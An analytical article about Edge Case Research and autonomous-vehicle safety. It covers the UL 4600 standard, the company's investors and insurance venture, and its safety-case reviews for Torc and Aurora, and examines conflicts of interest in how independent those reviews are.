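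Wagner wanted developers to be able to fix such problems quickly. One of the hosts objected that a team that rushes out new software can't have tested it fully, and may add as much risk as it removes. Wagner accepted this and suggested testing a fix in simulation, then in a few vehicles with safety drivers, before releasing it to the whole fleet. He wanted developers to be able to certify and release a fix within a day, but said the industry was nowhere near that.

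### Would two assessors agree?

UL 4600 requires the developer to audit itself and then get an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of the developer's own employees. Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside organisation instead. A company that passes receives no special certificate and does not have to announce the result. Koopman said "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." This is a serious weakness in a standard meant to make safety claims more believable.

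Wagner acknowledged on the podcast that many people wonder how anyone could assess a safety case under UL 4600, since every company's will be different. One developer might base its argument mostly on simulation and another on years of driving with safety drivers. An outside assessor used to checking products against fixed limits has no obvious way to compare the two.

Wagner proposed a shared template, one level more detailed than the standard. He argued that a limited number of robotics professors teach a limited number of ways to build these systems, so developers face many of the same questions. A template could set out the common claims and the evidence each one needs. Edge Case Research had written such a framework and was sharing it with customers and with state and federal officials. Wagner expected it to help traditional certification bodies make progress within about a year.

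A template would probably solve part of the problem. If every developer has to answer the same question about missed pedestrians in the same place, an assessor can see at once who has no answer. It is less clear how a template would show whether an answer is good enough. Developers who learned from the same professors still use different sensors, training data and streets, and UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk to judge them by. Templates also encourage box-ticking. Ben Lewis, a vice president at Edge Case Research who had come from the insurance industry, described on the podcast how insurers used to ask developers whether they followed a particular safety standard, hear "yes", and move on. He wanted assessors to examine the evidence and return to it over time, which takes skilled people as well as a good form.

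### The investors

On 13 June 2019, while UL was still developing the standard, Edge Case Research announced $7 million in seed funding (early investment in exchange for part of the company). Chris Urmson, co-founder and chief executive of the self-driving developer Aurora, led the round with Ansys. Davidson (2019) reported in *Pittsburgh self-driving safety firm Edge Case announces $7 million in funding* that the money would pay for work on Hologram and let the company grow from about 40 to about 60 employees.

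The other investors were Trucks Venture Capital, Blue Tree Allied Angels, and the venture arms of Lockheed Martin and Liberty Mutual. Symonds (2019) reported in *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* that Urmson and Matt Zack, an Ansys vice president, would join the board.

Several of these investors had a practical use for the company's work. Ansys signed an agreement that September to combine Hologram with its simulation tools, as Symonds (2019) reported in *ANSYS and Edge Case Research combine efforts to improve edge case simulations*. The agreement led to SCADE Vision and gave Hologram a much larger sales force than a company of about 40 people could have afforded. Lockheed Martin was already a partner of Edge Case Research in defence work.

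Liberty Mutual, one of the largest US insurers, began a pilot of Hologram, which it hoped would help it decide which self-driving companies to insure, what to charge them and how to help them reduce their risks. Insurers can set prices for human drivers from long accident records, but a new self-driving system has almost no record, so evidence about its perception could be valuable. Liberty Mutual didn't publish results from the pilot when it announced the investment, and a low number of frames flagged by Hologram doesn't mean that a system will rarely crash. Business Insurance covered the announcement in June 2019, though one job directory dates the investment to 2026.

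Some organisations had several roles in the arrangement. Aurora and Liberty Mutual both had people on the UL 4600 panel. Aurora was also developing the kind of vehicle the standard covers, while its chief executive owned part of a company that sold help with meeting it. Standards panels usually include companies with a stake in the outcome, because those companies have much of the expertise. But this overlap is another reason to prefer assessors with no financial ties to the developer.

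The company raised more money around 2021, though sources disagree about the amount and the date. Smart Business Dealmakers, citing the investment database PitchBook, reported that undisclosed investors had put in $8 million, bringing the total to $15 million, which is consistent with the $7 million from 2019. By then Wagner had learned enough from Liberty Mutual to think that insurance might persuade developers to invest in safety, and the company began moving into the insurance business.

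## Insurance, a new chief executive and reviews of driverless trucks

The insurance plan depended on nLoop, Edge Case Research's software for keeping a safety case current. The company also used the name for the shared safety-case template that Wagner was promoting. With the software and its own engineers, Edge Case could check over time whether a developer still had good evidence for the claims in the template.

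Ben Lewis, whose team ran the insurance work, explained the plan alongside Wagner on the Center for Auto Safety's podcast in late 2022 or early 2023. Insurers judge human drivers by factors such as age and experience, which don't apply to software. Edge Case would assess the developer against the template, looking at its technology, its safety culture and how well it ran its vehicles day to day. It would still consider some of the usual factors for business customers, such as financial health.

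The buyers would be the developers or the fleets that operated their trucks. Edge Case would track a developer's safety performance indicators and reward it if its risk fell. Suppose a developer's trucks brake hard for no reason five times per 10,000 miles in January, but only once by June. If nothing else has got worse, the developer has a good argument for a lower premium. An insurer that examined the company only once, before selling the policy, would not know about the improvement.

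Lewis also wanted to record whether a person or the software was driving for each mile, because insurers often couldn't tell which had been in control at a given moment. A truck with a safety driver needs much the same legal cover as one without, but the risk is different.

Edge Case planned to start with Level 4 trucks. Wagner said it was already working with nearly every company in that market, but it was not yet selling insurance.

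### Why a robotics company wanted to sell insurance

The United States had no federal minimum standard for how well a self-driving system had to perform. Wagner compared this with his company's defence business, where government rules require a safety assessment of every new system. Those rules gave Edge Case a clear way into the defence market, but commercial developers could decline an assessment.

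They were also protective of their data. Wagner thought that asking them to disclose it would usually fail unless a regulator required it, so Edge Case offered a trade. The developer would share some of its safety indicators and let an outsider check how it managed safety, in return for advice from engineers who had worked with the rest of the industry. Insurance would add a financial reward.

A safety review by an insurer has one advantage over an ordinary paid review, because an insurer that misjudges a truck has to help pay for the crash. But insurance encourages developers to make trucks safer only if the premiums are large enough to matter. If better safety engineering costs a developer $5 million a year and saves it $500,000 in premiums, insurance alone gives it no reason to spend the money. The developer could also choose an insurer that asks fewer questions.

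Wagner called insurance one piece of the puzzle and said that regulators still had to work out their rules. He agreed with a host who wanted a third party to review self-driving vehicles before they went on the road. He and Koopman had been calling for outside review since 2017.

### Public caution and software updates

Wagner thought the public was right to be wary of self-driving cars until developers had proved them safe. He said airline passengers mostly risk their own safety, but a self-driving car also puts everyone around it at risk. He mentioned a test vehicle in Pittsburgh that had driven into a line where children were being picked up from a summer programme.

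He also warned against relying on average risk. A pedestrian detector may be better at finding people who walk than people who use wheelchairs. If it misses one walking pedestrian in 10,000 but one wheelchair user in 100, wheelchair users face a hundred times the risk. But if only one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, this raises the overall miss rate by only about a tenth, which a developer could easily overlook. Wagner proposed searching the safety indicators for groups of scenarios with unusually high risk, then having safety engineers find the cause. He said the best remedy might be to restrict where the vehicle drives, although roboticists tend to look for a fix within the machine-learning system.

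Wagner's advice on software updates depended on which part of the software had changed. A developer can test a new version of its perception software on old recordings, because the recorded images stay the same whatever the software detects. The evidence grows as the developer collects more recordings. Old recordings don't work for testing the software that steers and brakes, because a new version might have put the truck half a metre further left, where the cameras would have recorded something else. Wagner said even minor changes to this software can invalidate earlier test data. He recommended testing it in a simulation that responds to the truck's movements, or using mathematical methods to prove that it behaves correctly.

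That makes his hope of certifying and releasing a fix within a day more plausible for a pedestrian detector than for a braking controller. But even a better detector can affect the timing of the truck's braking, so the developer would still have to test the whole system.

### No sign of a policy

By mid-2023, the insurance business was called Edge Case Insurance. A notice in Insurtech Magazine (2023) announced its launch and said it was "exploring a partnership" with Apollo ibott, part of the specialist insurer Apollo. The article around the notice described the partnership as if it already existed. In it, Apollo's Chris Moore said Edge Case was a managing general agent for autonomous vehicles, trying to connect the developers' engineering knowledge with the insurance industry's expertise.

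A managing general agent typically assesses customers, sets prices and issues policies on behalf of an insurer, which carries most or all of the risk. This arrangement would have suited a small company that understood self-driving trucks but could not afford to pay for a serious motorway crash. It would also have weakened the incentive Wagner described on the podcast, where he said Edge Case would take on some of the risk itself. An agent that earns commission on each sale but pays little when a truck crashes has a reason to assess customers generously.

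No public record shows Edge Case Insurance writing a policy. In February 2024, a radio notice by Russo and Kersting still described the company as helping customers "measure, manage, and insure" the risks of self-driving software. AutoSens' *About Edge Case Risk Management* gives the same description of a business of that name. Wagner was still discussing the subject that May in Ride AI's *Navigating Insurance & Risk in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which presents Edge Case as a provider of risk-assessment technology.

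By October 2024 the company had changed "insure" to "mitigate" in its description of itself. Its descriptions from 2025 and 2026 don't mention insurance. The company probably gave up the plan, or at least stopped promoting it, though it may have arranged some cover privately.

Other companies found insurance for driverless vehicles. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto partners with Marsh for custom autonomous truck fleet insurance* describes how the broker Marsh placed the driverless-truck developer Bot Auto's cover with an established insurer. In March 2026, Apollo (2026) announced an arrangement with Marsh to insure autonomous vehicles on Uber's platform. Wagner and Lewis were therefore right that developers and operators would need specialised insurance, but it is less clear that these companies needed to buy it from a safety-engineering company.

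### A chief executive from defence

In October 2024, Edge Case announced that Nathan Parker had become chief executive and that Wagner would stay as chief product officer. Parker had spent much of his career in the Department of Defense, where he led the creation of the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office. He came from Kodiak Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, where he had run the defence and public-sector business.

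The company gave no reason for the change. Parker's background suited a business already doing a good deal of military work. Edge Case Defense advertised for a *System Safety Engineer* to help make complex systems safe for the US military. Defence customers also had to have their systems assessed, which was the commercial advantage Wagner had described on the podcast.

It is unclear whether Wagner is still chief product officer in 2026. The company's later announcements about truck reviews and a new software product quote Parker and don't mention Wagner. A chief product officer would normally play a large part in developing a new product, but there is no public evidence of what Wagner contributed to this one.

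### Torc and Aurora

On 19 August 2025, Torc (2025), a Virginia company that develops self-driving heavy trucks, announced that Edge Case would carry out a series of independent assessments of Torc's safety case. Torc plans to launch driverless long-haul trucks in the United States by 2027.

Edge Case first assesses the framework of the safety case and Torc's criteria for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, and will later assess the finished evidence. It uses best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and guidance from the Open Autonomy Safety Case, a published framework for safety cases.

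Torc has designed its trucks to reach a safe place if a sensor fails, preferably a truck stop or an exit ramp. A developer making that claim has to decide how many failures to test, at what speeds and in what weather, and how many unsuccessful stops it will tolerate. If an assessor reviews those criteria before testing begins, the developer will find it harder to lower them after a disappointing test.

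Torc says in *Building the Torc Driverless Safety Case* that its trucks may not run without a driver until a third party has endorsed the safety case. This formally allows an assessor to block driverless operation, though Torc set the condition itself and could presumably change it. Torc doesn't name the third party in the passage and has not announced an endorsement from Edge Case.

Aurora hired Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026, when it was already operating driverless trucks and was expanding its network. Edge Case announced the results that June, after a three-month review. It had examined the structure of Aurora's entire safety case and a sample of the claims in it. Edge Case chose the sample and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It compared the safety case with several sets of requirements and guidance:

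- safety elements outlined by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration;
- UL 4600;
- ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing dangerous faults in vehicle electronics and software;
- guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

Edge Case concluded that the safety case was well structured, substantively in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. It also found that Aurora's claims were "backed by hard facts".

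The announcement gives neither the size of the sample nor any problems that the reviewers found, so it is hard to know how far to trust the last conclusion. Suppose a safety case contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 have poor evidence. A reviewer who checks 60 at random has about a 29% chance of missing all 20. Concentrating on the most dangerous or doubtful claims could work much better, and Edge Case may have done that, but it didn't publish how it chose the claims to review.

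The announcement also goes further than the findings in saying that the review emphasises the Aurora Driver's "readiness for America's highways". A well-organised and well-maintained safety case is good evidence that a company takes the work seriously, but it doesn't show how often the trucks will crash, and UL 4600 sets no acceptable crash rate.

Edge Case called the work "one of the first" comprehensive outside reviews of a self-driving safety case, which seems fair. Seven months earlier, Waymo (2025) had announced that TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and the remote staff who help its vehicles.

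### Guardian

Edge Case launched its software platform, Guardian, in 2026, probably between mid-July and 2 September. Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk* reports that the company had already signed six customer agreements, in commercial and defence work. Torc was one of the six, according to CCJ's *Developing autonomous truck safety, route-based insurance & more*.

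Guardian connects a system's design, hazard analyses, test results and safety claims in a model that Edge Case calls a Digital Safety Twin. It uses AI to show how a change in one part may affect risk elsewhere. If engineers replace a truck's radar, for example, they need to know which hazards depended on the old radar, which claims relied on its test results and which tests to repeat. Finding all of these by hand in a large safety case is slow, and people miss some.

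The platform can also write and review safety documents, with links to the evidence behind them. A language model can produce a convincing hazard analysis that leaves out a hazard. Engineers can follow the links to check the statements in an analysis, but the links won't help them find hazards it omits. The launch reports give no figures for how many hazards Guardian misses.

Guardian has much the same purpose as the older nLoop, though it is unclear whether it uses any of nLoop's software. The commercial plan is simpler because Edge Case sells the platform directly to developers and doesn't need an insurer to reward them for using it.

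### How independent are the reviews?

Aurora paid for its own review. That is normal, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but it means an assessor known for harsh reports may lose customers. The larger problem is that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board.

Edge Case disclosed this in the announcement and said that Urmson isn't involved in choosing projects and doesn't review or influence the content of reports. There is no evidence that he interfered. But a board normally appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him, so Parker answers partly to the head of a company that his staff assessed. The staff would know this even if Urmson never asked about the review, so keeping him away from the report doesn't remove the pressure on them.

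The two companies had other connections. Aurora had earlier named an Edge Case engineer, Victoria Chibuogu Nneji, in a list of outside experts published with the news of its safety report. The 2026 announcement lists press contacts at both companies. These ties make "independent" a generous description, though they don't make the findings wrong, and Edge Case's familiarity with Aurora may have helped it ask better questions. Aurora could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the full report, including the sample and any weaknesses, or by asking a company with no ties to it to repeat part of the work.

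Torc's arrangement raises a different problem. In FreightWaves' *Torc partners with EdgeCase to develop comprehensive driverless safety case*, Torc's safety chief, Steve Kenner, said Edge Case was a partner "to help us with our driverless safety case". Edge Case also assesses that safety case, and now sells Torc its Guardian software, which can help write it. If Guardian misses a hazard, Edge Case's reviewers would have to find a mistake in their own company's product, possibly while using Guardian themselves.

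Early advice is valuable because an overlooked hazard costs far less to address at the design stage than after a fleet is on the road. Torc would lose much of that benefit if its assessor gave no advice until the end. Edge Case could sensibly keep advising Torc and supplying Guardian, while a different company gives the final endorsement that Torc requires before it removes the drivers.
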